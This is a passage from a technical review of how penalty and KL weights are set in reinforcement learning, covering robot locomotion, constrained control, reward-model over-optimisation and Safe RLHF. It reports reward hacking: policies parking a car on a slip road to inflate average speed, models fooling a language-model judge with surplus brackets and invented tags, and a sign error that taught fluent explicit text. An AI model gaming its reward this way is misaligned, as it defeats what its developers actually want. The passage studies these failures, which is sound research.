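Later projects use a similar method. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025), which trains legged robots that also handle objects with their limbs, raises its penalties linearly from zero over the first 10,000 training steps and then holds them constant. *Shape Your Body* (2026) lists 19 penalties for a walking robot, along with a curriculum coefficient between 0 and 1.

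Other designers adjust the penalties to the robot's skill. In *GeCCo*, the penalty scale depends on a difficulty level that rises when the robot completes at least 10 stages of an episode and falls when it completes fewer than 5. *Hold My Beer* (2025), which trains a humanoid to walk gently while keeping its hand steady, multiplies all negative rewards by a factor that starts at 0.5. The factor shrinks by 0.01 per cent when episodes last less than 0.4 seconds, grows by 0.01 per cent when they last more than 2.1 seconds, and never exceeds 1. It takes about 6,900 increases to go from 0.5 to 1. These rules ease the penalties for a robot that keeps failing, but because they respond to task performance, a robot that stays upright by striking the ground harder would get the same penalty increase as a gentle one.

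*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) also raises its penalties from zero, but it gives better evidence on whether weights transfer between robots. It trains on many generated robot bodies and averages each joint or foot term over the number of joints or feet, so that a body with more joints does not automatically receive a larger penalty. One set of weights then worked for all the bodies, although the paper still changes four of them for humanoids to improve the gait, tripling the weight on departures from normal joint positions from 14.4 to 43.2. Comparison with the six MuJoCo robots suggests that much of the difficulty in transferring weights comes from the units of the penalized quantities, and that designers can remove this part beforehand.

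Some successful robots were trained with constant penalty weights. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the terrain instead, favouring terrain that the robot can cross between 50 and 90 per cent of the time. The robot can therefore earn some reward early in training, so the penalties are less likely to outweigh it. *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (2026) lists a single weight for each penalty on a humanoid: 10 for exceeding joint limits, and 0.1 each for abrupt changes of action and for unwanted contacts.

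The reward in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* has another feature that protects a constant weight. The reward for speed grows until the robot reaches 0.6 metres per second in the commanded direction and is flat from there on. In symbols, it is

0.05 × exp(−2 × (v − 0.6)²) for speeds v below 0.6, and 0.05 above

so a robot at a standstill gets 0.024 per step and a robot at full speed gets 0.050. Speeding up can therefore add at most 0.026 per step. The penalty is 0.02 for each part of the body, other than a foot, that touches the ground. A faster gait that causes two such contacts at every step can never pay through speed alone, however skilled the robot becomes. A warehouse robot paid per parcel has no such ceiling, and each new trick for delivering more parcels can raise the trade-off again. Capping the task reward is a cheap safeguard where the designer can say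 how much performance is enough, though it also removes the incentive to do better than that.

### Trying several weights on one task

In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) trained agents to run a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear reactor. The agents had to follow changes in electricity demand while keeping one temperature above a minimum and another below a maximum. The researchers tried five fixed penalty weights and an adaptive version with a separate multiplier for each temperature, and tested each agent on 30 episodes.

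| Weight | Share of time in violation | Return minus number of violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37.0% | −1,600 |
| 0.2 | 9.2% | −746 |
| 0.3 | 0.39% | −262 |
| 0.4 | 0.33% | −258 |
| 0.5 | 0.49% | −273 |
| Adaptive | 0.15% | −252 |

The adaptive version did best, but any weight from 0.3 to 0.5 came close, and Sun and colleagues note that 0.4 and 0.5 happened to be near the values their algorithm had learned. So a good fixed weight exists for this task, and the adaptive method's main advantage is that it removes the need to search for one. Setting the weight too low was the more serious error, since lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 multiplied the time in violation by 95, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 made little difference. The task also suits fixed weights because the reward is minus the squared gap between the power supplied and the power demanded. The maximum reward is therefore zero, which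 limits what an agent can gain by breaking the temperature limits.

On a harder task, too large a weight can be about as bad as too small a one. In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) simulated a hybrid vehicle whose battery had to finish a 3,605-step trip with between 54.8 and 55.2 per cent of full charge. Over the last fifth of training, the battery met this target 39.8 per cent of the time with a penalty setting of 100, 79.7 per cent with 350, and 49.2 per cent with 1,000. They attribute the decline at 1,000 to the noise that a very large penalty on the final step adds to the training updates.

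The number they varied was the upper cap on an adaptive multiplier, not a fixed weight. In their main runs, the multiplier stayed close to its cap of 350, so the cap acted much like a fixed weight in those runs. Each setting in the sweep was run only once. At the chosen settings, four runs with different random seeds ranged from 66.9 to 84.0 per cent, a spread of 17 points, so the falls of 30 and 40 points on either side of 350 are probably real. No setting came near the target of 99 per cent.

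The best penalty also depends on the rest of the algorithm. Rownak and colleagues use a second weight, which favours trips that end closer to the target charge. When they set it to 0.10, the success rate was 75.0 per cent with a cap of 300 and 49.2 per cent with a cap of 1,000. When they set it to 0.01, the higher cap did better, with a success rate of 58.1 per cent compared with 51.1 per cent. An engineer who found the best penalty first and then adjusted the other weight could easily end up with the wrong penalty.

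In some sweeps on SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles with patterns of living cells, no penalty weight gave a good result. An agent must do a job on the grid without disrupting the patterns around it, and the penalty applies to these side effects. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, published by the experiment-tracking software company Weights & Biases, reports sweeps on three tasks. When the job was to create patterns, agents achieved either a moderately high reward or few side effects, never both. All of them had negative overall scores, so an agent that did nothing would have beaten them. That result depends on the scoring formula, which multiplies reward by 75 and side effects by 200.

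Removing patterns was easier, and the agents generally scored well. The exact weight hardly mattered until it reached about 0.35. Beyond that, performance dropped quickly, and at slightly higher weights side effects fell almost to zero as the agents gave up on the task. The trade-off rule predicts an abrupt switch like this when no weight makes an intermediate policy the best choice. But the rule can't explain why agents trained with weights just past the switch performed worse and also caused more side effects. The policies from smaller weights earned more reward and caused fewer side effects, so they would have scored better at any weight, but training failed to find them. Part of the damage from a large penalty is therefore a failure of learning, as Tessler and colleagues suspected.

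In the third task, the agent had to reach an exit. It could cross a region of fragile green patterns or one of yellow patterns that soon recover from any disturbance. Larger penalties reduced the side effects somewhat, but the effects remained substantial at every weight, and no agent reliably learned to take the yellow route. Weights & Biases describe telling the two kinds of pattern apart as an open problem. A larger penalty subtracts more reward for each disruption but gives the agent little help in working out which cells are fragile.

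### More capable agents and longer training

None of these sweeps varies the agent's capability. Pan and colleagues did vary it, in experiments with flawed rewards. They used four environments: a road network on which the agent drives some of the cars, a simulated pandemic in which it tightens or loosens social distancing, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes. For each flawed reward, they trained agents of different sizes, varying the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and measured the true reward, the one the designer wanted. As a check, they also varied the number of training steps in Riverraid, the precision of the car's acceleration in traffic, and the amount of testing for infection in the pandemic.

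Only four of the nine flawed rewards have the right terms with the wrong weights. Two traffic rewards penalise acceleration or lane changes too lightly, one pandemic reward gives too little weight to health, and one Riverraid reward gives too little weight to smooth movement. Of the four, only the reward that penalised lane changes too lightly led larger models to a lower true reward, and their behaviour changed abruptly at a certain model size.

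The other five rewards measure the wrong thing or measure it in the wrong place, and larger models earned a lower true reward in four of them. In one of the five, Pan and colleagues wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed, so the error was in what they measured and not in a penalty weight. Larger models learned to stop a car on the slip road so that it never slowed the traffic on the motorway, which raised the average speed but left the car's passengers waiting.

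One of the five cases is less clear-cut. Pan and colleagues classify a pandemic reward that omits the political cost of restrictions as a reward with the wrong terms, but omitting a cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero. With this reward, larger models imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see much sign of infection. Counting this case, two of the five weighting errors grew worse with capability. This shows that the problem occurs, but nine hand-made rewards are not enough to establish how common it is. The results also depend heavily on how far the experiment's designers shrank each weight.

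Pan and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could spot the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller model that people had judged acceptable. For the two traffic rewards with wrong weights, one simple distance measure rated a problematic policy as farther from the smaller model than an acceptable policy 81 per cent of the time in one case and 89 per cent in the other. For the pandemic reward without political cost, the figure was 45 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. Such comparisons may therefore catch some failing weights when nobody can measure the true cost directly, but not reliably.

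There is little evidence that the penalised quantity rises along with return during training while the weight stays fixed. Tessler and colleagues infer their claim from the general fact that returns rise, and do not point to a run in which torque also rose. The closest result comes from Pan and colleagues, who varied the length of training in Riverraid. The true reward favours staying alive and moving smoothly, and the flawed reward penalises jerky movement too lightly. Both rewards rose at first, but with more training the flawed reward kept rising while the true reward fell.

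Pan and colleagues don't give jerkiness separately, but a little algebra recovers its direction. Suppose both rewards are weighted sums of the same two quantities, survival S and jerkiness J:

flawed reward = S − u × J

true reward = S − v × J, with v larger than u

Subtracting one from the other gives

true reward = flawed reward − (v − u) × J

If the flawed reward rises while the true reward falls, J must have risen, and so must survival, which equals the flawed reward plus u × J. Return and cost therefore both rose under a constant weight, as they should if the weight is too small for a skilled agent. This is a single result from a video game, with jerky flying in place of a safety cost. The paper's summary also lists this reward among those that did no harm, apparently because it is based on model size.

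Longer training can also make a policy less safe for reasons largely unrelated to the trade-off. Rownak and colleagues found that extending training from 800 updates to 1,000 or 1,200 lost up to 47 percentage points. They attribute this to the policy's choices becoming too deterministic, and do not suggest that the vehicle had learned to earn more reward by missing its target. A rise in cost is a sign that the weight is too small only if return also rises. Comparing runs with two neighbouring weights can help distinguish the two causes if both runs continue from the same late-training checkpoint.

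## Setting the KL penalty in language-model training

The weight β on the KL penalty can be too small or too large, just like the weights on robots' penalties. But with the KL penalty, a formula gives the policy that training leads to, so an engineer can calculate exactly how a change in the reward scale affects that policy.

### The policy that a given β leads to

For a single prompt, let ρ(y) be the reference model's probability of response y, π(y) the new model's probability and r(y) the score. Training maximises the average, over the new model's responses, of

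r(y) − β × log(π(y) / ρ(y))

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI project that trained GPT-2 on human judgements, give the policy that does best on this objective:

π*(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, take logs of the formula, which gives r(y) = β × log(π*(y) / ρ(y)) + β × log Z. Putting this in place of r(y) turns the objective into

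β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*.

Scores enter the formula only as r / β, so doubling every score has exactly the same effect as halving β.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, and the reward model scores one of them 1 point higher. With β at 0.5, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer become e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1.

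| Gap in scores | β | Odds | Share of the higher-scored answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 0.33 nats |
| 2 | 0.5 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 0.60 nats |
| 1 | 0.25 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 0.60 nats |
| 2 | 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 0.33 nats |

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The largest possible divergence here is 0.69 nats, which occurs when the model always gives the same answer. If the reward model scores the wrong answer higher, doubling its scores cuts the share of right answers from 12 per cent to 2 per cent, even with β unchanged.

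At the best policy, β equals the marginal trade-off, which is the extra reward per extra nat of KL divergence. The test with two neighbouring weights confirms this. With a score gap of 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the average reward by 0.10 and the divergence by 0.28 nats, a trade-off of 0.37, which lies between the two weights. The divergence also changes smoothly with β, so any divergence up to the maximum can be reached with some β. There are none of the gaps that can put a cost limit out of reach of every fixed weight.

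The formula describes where training ends up if it runs long enough. Ziegler and colleagues trained a small model to write positive text. After 2 million samples, it earned much less reward than the estimated best policy at the same KL divergence, but more training closed most of the gap. A short run is therefore weak evidence that β is large enough for a longer one.

### Steering β towards a target

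Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the models hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β. Each update has four steps:

1. Measure the current KL divergence from the reference model.
2. Subtract the target and divide by the target, which gives the relative error.
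3. Limit the error to the range from −0.2 to 0.2.
4. Multiply β by 1 + 0.1 × error.

If the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9 nats, the relative error is 0.5. The limit reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2 per cent. If the measured divergence is 5.4 nats, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1 per cent.

If the reward model's scores suddenly doubled, β would have to double to restore the old policy. At 2 per cent per update, that takes 35 updates, a small part of the about 1,950 batches in each writing-style run. The model can drift too far in the meantime, but the controller, unlike a fixed β, corrects for the change of scale even if nobody notices the change.

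Engineers still have to choose the KL target. Ziegler and colleagues used 10 nats for positive text and 6 for vivid description. For summaries they used a fixed β instead, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They also rescaled the reward model so that its scores for the reference model's responses had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This keeps β comparable across retrained reward models, but it doesn't control the spread of scores for the model being trained.

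Later projects had mixed results with similar controllers. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes a search over starting values of β from 0.2 to 0.4. The researchers still discarded every run that ended above 20 nats, because they had found that such runs produced repetitive text that exploited the reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO with an adaptive β starting at 0.05 began to lose reward partway through training because the model had moved so far from the reference that the KL term outweighed the reward. A controller that reacts late can therefore let the model drift too far and then penalize it too heavily.

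### The KL penalty and over-optimisation

A model that keeps raising its reward-model score eventually produces worse answers, an effect known as over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect using a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, which avoided the cost of collecting many human labels. They used the gold model's labels on pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model on a proxy's scores and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

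The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, this curve fitted the results:

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and the initial model's score is 0. The score peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to 0 at log d = a/b. Between these points d grows by a factor of e, so the divergence, d², grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. On this curve, a model that drifts to 7.4 times the divergence at the peak has lost all the score it gained from training.

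Gao and colleagues ran most experiments with β set to 0. When they varied β, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. A larger β made the model stop moving sooner, much like ending the run early. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold score, so the proxy score became more misleading. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

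"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in gold score mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are usually better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Labeling new responses from the current policy and retraining the reward model on them addresses this cause directly. Under simplifying assumptions, covering the same distance d in k equal rounds, each with a retrained reward model, adds b × d × log k to the final gold score, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and b is a fitted coefficient.

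Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that no β helps in some cases where a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose that a share p of the reference model's responses score at least t by mistake and are no better than average. A new model can behave like the reference except that, with a small probability q, it gives one of these responses. Its average score rises by roughly q × t or more, and its KL divergence from the reference is at most q × log(1/p).

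If p is 1/t², then with t at a million and q at 0.001, the average score rises by about 1,000 for at most 0.028 nats of KL divergence, though the answers have not improved. A larger t raises the score even more per nat, so no positive β prevents this, and Z becomes infinite in the formula for the best policy. If errors follow a bell curve instead, log(1/p) grows roughly as t²/2, so each nat adds only about 2/t points, and with any positive β the penalty for extreme scores eventually exceeds the gain. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. Their heavy-tailed result is therefore more a warning about future reward signals than an explanation of the decline that Gao and colleagues saw.

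*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends Gao and colleagues' curve to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The curve fitted how often the model's answers were preferred to human-written ones, with half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

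More recent evidence suggests that the KL penalty does more than imitate early stopping. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight language model, to follow general instructions. They stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. Even so, the models trained with a KL penalty beat the reference answers more often, at 17, 28 and 53 per cent of the time from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 13, 22 and 44 per cent without it. The comparison slightly favours the penalty, because the researchers searched for the best β and the unpenalised runs had no such setting to tune.

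### When the penalty holds the model back

The penalty from a fixed β can also become too strong. The reward for a correct answer stays the same throughout training, but the KL penalty grows as the model moves away from the reference model it started from. *ProRL* (2025), which studies long training runs for reasoning, addresses this by replacing the reference with a copy of the current model when reward stops improving. This resets the penalty to zero, so the model can move again. DeepSeek does the same on a fixed schedule, replacing its reference every 400 steps.

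Resetting the reference model weakens the anchor to the original model. If training reaches the best policy before each reset, every period multiplies the probabilities by exp(r / β) again, so k periods produce the same policy as a single period with β / k. In the two-answer example with β at 0.5, the odds are 7.4 to 1 after one period, 55 to 1 after two and 403 to 1 after three. At the end of the second period, the model is 0.07 nats from its current reference but 0.60 nats from the original model, so the measured divergence understates the total drift. An engineer who relies on the penalty to preserve the original model's behaviour needs to log the distance from that model as well.

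By this reasoning, a smaller β or one that decays from period to period should work as well as resets. Ackermann and colleagues compared both with resets every 200 steps on the task of summarizing Reddit posts, using a gold reward model to score the summaries. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, no fixed β matched resets. Dividing β by the number of the current period clearly beat a fixed β but also fell short of resets. In one pair of runs, one with resets and one without, scores from the training reward model were similar after 1,200 steps, as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold score.

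They conclude that resets help because of the path that training takes. Late in each period, the gradients shrink and the model settles in a flat region, where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the reward. They argue that flat regions are safer because flaws in a reward model tend to be sharp peaks. Their proof assumes continuous actions, whereas words are discrete, but in their experiments the reward model did become more accurate as the gradients shrank.

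Resets do not always help. On the Reddit task, they raised the win rate from 62 to 78 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, from 69 to 76 for a larger Pythia and from 54 to 70 for a small Qwen model. They made no real difference for a larger Qwen model (82.0 per cent against 82.5). On general instructions, resets did better than a fixed β only for the smallest of three models, by half a percentage point, and did 3.6 points worse for the largest.

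### Keeping the term or dropping it

The case for setting β to zero is strongest when a program can check the answer. A rule that compares a number with the correct one stays reliable on unfamiliar text, unlike a reward model, so there is less reason to stay near the reference model. Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the KL penalty, while the developers of Kimi K2 kept it for stability.

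Their own experiments on school mathematics compare the two kinds of reward. In some runs, rules checked the answer, and in others, a small language model with access to the correct answer marked it from 1 to 5. Each cell gives the percentage of test problems solved after training.

| Reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
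| Rules | 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Model as judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Model as judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

When rules scored the outputs, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. When a judge scored them, the larger model collapsed without a penalty. Models learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented tags. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the penalty weight β for these tasks, so a smaller value might have reduced scores less in the runs with rules.

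Gradient regularisation, an alternative to the KL penalty, penalises large training gradients to keep the model in flat regions. It did best in all four comparisons, but it also requires choosing a weight. On the Reddit task, four weights, each about three times the previous one, gave win rates of 49, 58, 56 and 48 per cent.

Two projects from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about very small values of β. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and rewarded it for correctness and speed. After about 40 steps the model became unstable. It had always begun its reasoning with "Okay," but now began with odd phrases such as "Okay Amigos", and some steps later it produced nonsense. A β of 0.001 or 0.01 slowed learning without making the model more stable, and at 0.001 the reward levelled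 off while a run with no penalty kept improving. Strictly limiting the size of each gradient step and changing how the loss treats response length delayed the nonsense until step 100.

Liao, Xie and colleagues trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how far apart two objects are (*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, 2025). Without the KL term, training easily collapsed. A β of 0.0001, a tenth of the value that held back the kernel-writing model, prevented this. They suggest that the collapse may be due to the nature of spatial problems.

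Response length may explain part of the difference. A response's divergence is the sum of the divergences of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The kernel-writing model could produce more than 16,000 tokens at a time. If each of 16,000 tokens drifted by 0.1 nats, the total would be 1,600 nats. With a β of 0.001, the penalty would be 1.6 points, more than the 1.3 points a correct kernel received for matching the standard speed. For a 20-token answer with the same drift per token, the penalty would be 0.002 points. A value of β copied from a project with much shorter or longer responses is therefore close to meaningless. Neither paper tests this explanation, and the two projects also differ in model, task and training method.

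### How far a model can move

How far a model can diverge before its gold score starts to fall depends on the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models had a smaller b, which moves the peak of the gold score to a greater divergence. The size of the language model mattered little. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to over-optimise sooner, and they caution that they tried only two sizes.

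Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, found a less orderly pattern on the Reddit task. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability over many responses. Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away from the reference without immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at similar divergences. With an ordinary KL penalty, the largest model trained stably and stayed close to the reference.

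This is evidence that a safe divergence for one model may be unsafe for another, but it is weaker than Gao and colleagues' result. Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting once and acknowledge that chance could account for the odd position of the middle model. An entropy bonus also differs from a KL penalty because it does not pull a drifting model back. Neither study supports a rule for scaling β or a target divergence with model size. An engineer who changes either model has to find the peak again by having people or a stronger judge rate samples at several divergences.

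### Distance from the reference is not harm

The KL divergence measures how much a model's behaviour has changed but not whether it has become safer or more harmful, so a model can become less safe while its divergence stays constant. In the two-answer example, if one answer is safe and the other harmful, a model that gives the safe answer 88 per cent of the time has the same divergence, 0.33 nats, as one that gives the harmful answer 88 per cent of the time.

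Averaging the KL divergence over prompts makes it even less informative. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, and the reference model complies 1 per cent of the time. A new model that always complies diverges from the reference by log 100, or 4.6 nats, on those prompts, but by less than 0.0005 nats on average. Suppose another model opens every answer with a harmless greeting that the reference used once in 400 answers. It diverges by 6 nats, which equals Ziegler and colleagues' target for descriptive text. Gao and colleagues note more generally that small, well-aimed changes can alter behaviour substantially at a low divergence, while other changes raise the divergence without affecting the reward.

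Divergence is also a poor measure of how strongly a training method has optimized against the reward model. The simplest method, sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest score, gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 6 nats when n is 1,000 and about 10 when n is 60,000. Reinforcement learning diverges far more for the same improvement, so a divergence target that suits one method would be far too loose or too tight for another.

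An accident at OpenAI showed how bad a model can become while it stays close to natural language. During Ziegler and colleagues' project, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL term, so training still favoured natural text. The human labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, and the model therefore learned to write only these, fluently and in response to any opening. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when it had finished. They later suggested that any labeller should be able to stop a training run.

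## Weighing helpfulness against harmlessness

The KL penalty is the same for a harmful change as for a harmless one of equal size, so developers who want a safe chatbot usually score harm separately. The penalty weight on the harm score then sets how much a point of harm counts against a point of helpfulness, and both scales are learned. A warehouse collision counts as one unit in every training run, but a point of helpfulness can mean something different each time engineers retrain the reward model.

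### Where the scale of a score comes from

The Bradley–Terry rule turns a gap of 1 point into a 73 per cent preference and a gap of 3 points into 95 per cent. Run backwards, it gives the gap that fits a share p of people who prefer the better answer:

gap = log(p / (1 − p))

The gap therefore measures how predictable people's choice is, not how much the choice matters. If 95 per cent of people prefer an answer because its layout is slightly neater, that answer leads by 3 points on helpfulness. An answer that 73 per cent judge less harmful because it leaves out a dangerous instruction leads by only 1 point on harmlessness.

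Training tends to widen the gaps. The loss for a pair of answers is log(1 + e^−gap), which is 0.31 for a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 1 and 0.05 for one with a gap of 3. A reward model can therefore lower its loss on a pair it already ranks correctly by widening the gap. Wrongly ranked pairs limit this, because their loss rises from 1.31 to 3.05 over the same range. Suppose for simplicity that every pair has the same gap and the model ranks a share a of the pairs correctly. The average loss is then lowest at a gap of log(a / (1 − a)), which is 1.3 points at 78 per cent accuracy and 2.9 points at 95 per cent. On pairs that the model has memorised, accuracy approaches 100 per cent and the loss sets no limit on the gap.

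Some training settings limit the gap between the scores a model gives to two responses. In the Safe RLHF project, Dai and colleagues could add a penalty on the squared scores of the reward and cost models. They set the penalty's coefficient to 0 in the first round of training and 0.01 in the next two. For pairs that a model ranks perfectly, a coefficient of 0.01 stops the gap at about 3.9 points, while with 0 the gap would keep growing for as long as training continued. A setting unrelated to safety can therefore change the effect of a fixed safety weight.

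The amount of training data can also change the weight needed to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained reward and cost models for chatbots that accept images as well as text. With 5,000 pairs of answers, the reward model ranked 82.2 per cent correctly and the cost model 54.5 per cent. With 30,000 pairs, the figures were 86.3 and 80.4 per cent. By the simplified formula, the typical helpfulness gap would grow from 1.5 to 1.8 points, and the typical harmlessness gap from 0.2 to 1.4. A weight that balanced the two in a pilot project with 5,000 pairs would then be more than six times too large for the full dataset, making the chatbot too cautious. If the reward model improved more than the cost model, the weight would instead be too small, and the chatbot would not be cautious enough.

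### When a retrained reward model reverses the choice

Suppose a user asks how to lose ten kilos in two weeks. One answer explains why this is dangerous and suggests a slower plan, and the other sets out a starvation diet. The cost model scores the careful answer 2 points higher on harmlessness, and the reward model scores the diet 1 point higher on helpfulness. With a weight of 1 on harmlessness, the careful answer wins by 1 point overall.

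The engineers then retrain the reward model on more data, and the diet's lead on helpfulness grows to 3 points. The cost model, the weight and the two answers are unchanged, but the diet now scores 1 point higher overall. To restore the original choice, the weight would have to be above 1.5, up from 0.5 before. If the two answers start out equally likely and the KL weight is 0.1, the odds at the best policy change from about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the careful answer to about 22,000 to 1 against it.

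Comparing the two reward models' gaps on the same set of answers would reveal the problem, but testing their ranking accuracy would not, because both rank the diet first on helpfulness. The textbook-style overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends judging a trained system by fresh human ratings, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks, and not by its reward score alone. For a reward model, a calibration check would test whether 95 per cent of people prefer answers that lead by 3 points. If only 73 per cent do, the model is overconfident and its gaps are too wide. But a new model can pass this check and still upset the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness if the old model's gaps were wrong.

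Rescaling the penalty weight restores all the old choices only if retraining has multiplied every helpfulness gap by the same factor. Presumably, a reward model more often becomes more confident on some topics but not others, and then no single new weight restores them all.

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, give an upper bound on the weight that a harm limit requires. Take the best model within the limit, with score R*, and a very cautious model that scores only R₀ but beats the limit by a margin m. Both scores include the KL penalty. The multiplier λ that enforces the limit is then at most

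(R* − R₀) / m

This is because, at this multiplier, no model has a better combined score than the best permitted one. That includes the cautious model, so R₀ + λ × m cannot exceed R*. If R* is 6, R₀ is 0 and m is 2, λ never needs to be above 3. If R* and R₀ triple and m stays the same, the bound rises to 9.

Wachi and colleagues point out that it is easy to make a model cautious, since it only has to refuse anything doubtful. R* is unknown before training, but an engineer can substitute the score of a model trained with no harm term, which is at least as high as R*. The resulting weight errs on the side of safety and may well be large enough to make a chatbot refuse too much.

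Some developers report setting the balance by hand. DeepSeek, for example, gave the reward terms for R1 equal weights. Dai and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 as an approach that needs manual adjustment between reward and cost, although Llama 2 uses a gate on its safety score rather than a plain weighted sum.

### Safe RLHF and its seven fixed weights

Safe RLHF replaces the hand-set weight with a multiplier that changes in response to measured harm. Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters that gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts. They trained it in three rounds. In each round they collected and annotated answers from the current model, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the chatbot with PPO. From the second round on, they also attacked the chatbot with hostile prompts and added the successful ones to the training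 set.

Annotators agreed with each other more often when they ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately (69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety) than when they gave one combined preference (61.7 per cent). Since gaps in score reflect agreement, changing the annotators' instructions can also alter the scale of the scores.

During fine-tuning, the multiplier λ follows the rule

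log λ ← log λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

where α sets the speed. In the first round α was 0.01 and λ began at 1, so an average cost 2 points over the limit raised λ by about 2 per cent per update. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. A cost of −3 means that, according to the cost model, a response on the borderline between safe and unsafe has a 95 per cent chance of being judged the more harmful of the two.

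Annotators labelled 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's answers to a set of test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent after the third round. On the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into ratings, human judges put the final model 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. These gaps correspond to winning about 89 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness and 80 per cent on harmlessness.

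These large gains come from the whole procedure, which also added new prompts and preference data, retrained the reward and cost models, and tightened the limit. The fall to 2.45 per cent therefore cannot be attributed to the multiplier alone.

In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues trained chatbots on reward − ν × cost, with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and had GPT-4 compare their answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 and below favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still improved the chatbot less than the adaptive multiplier did.

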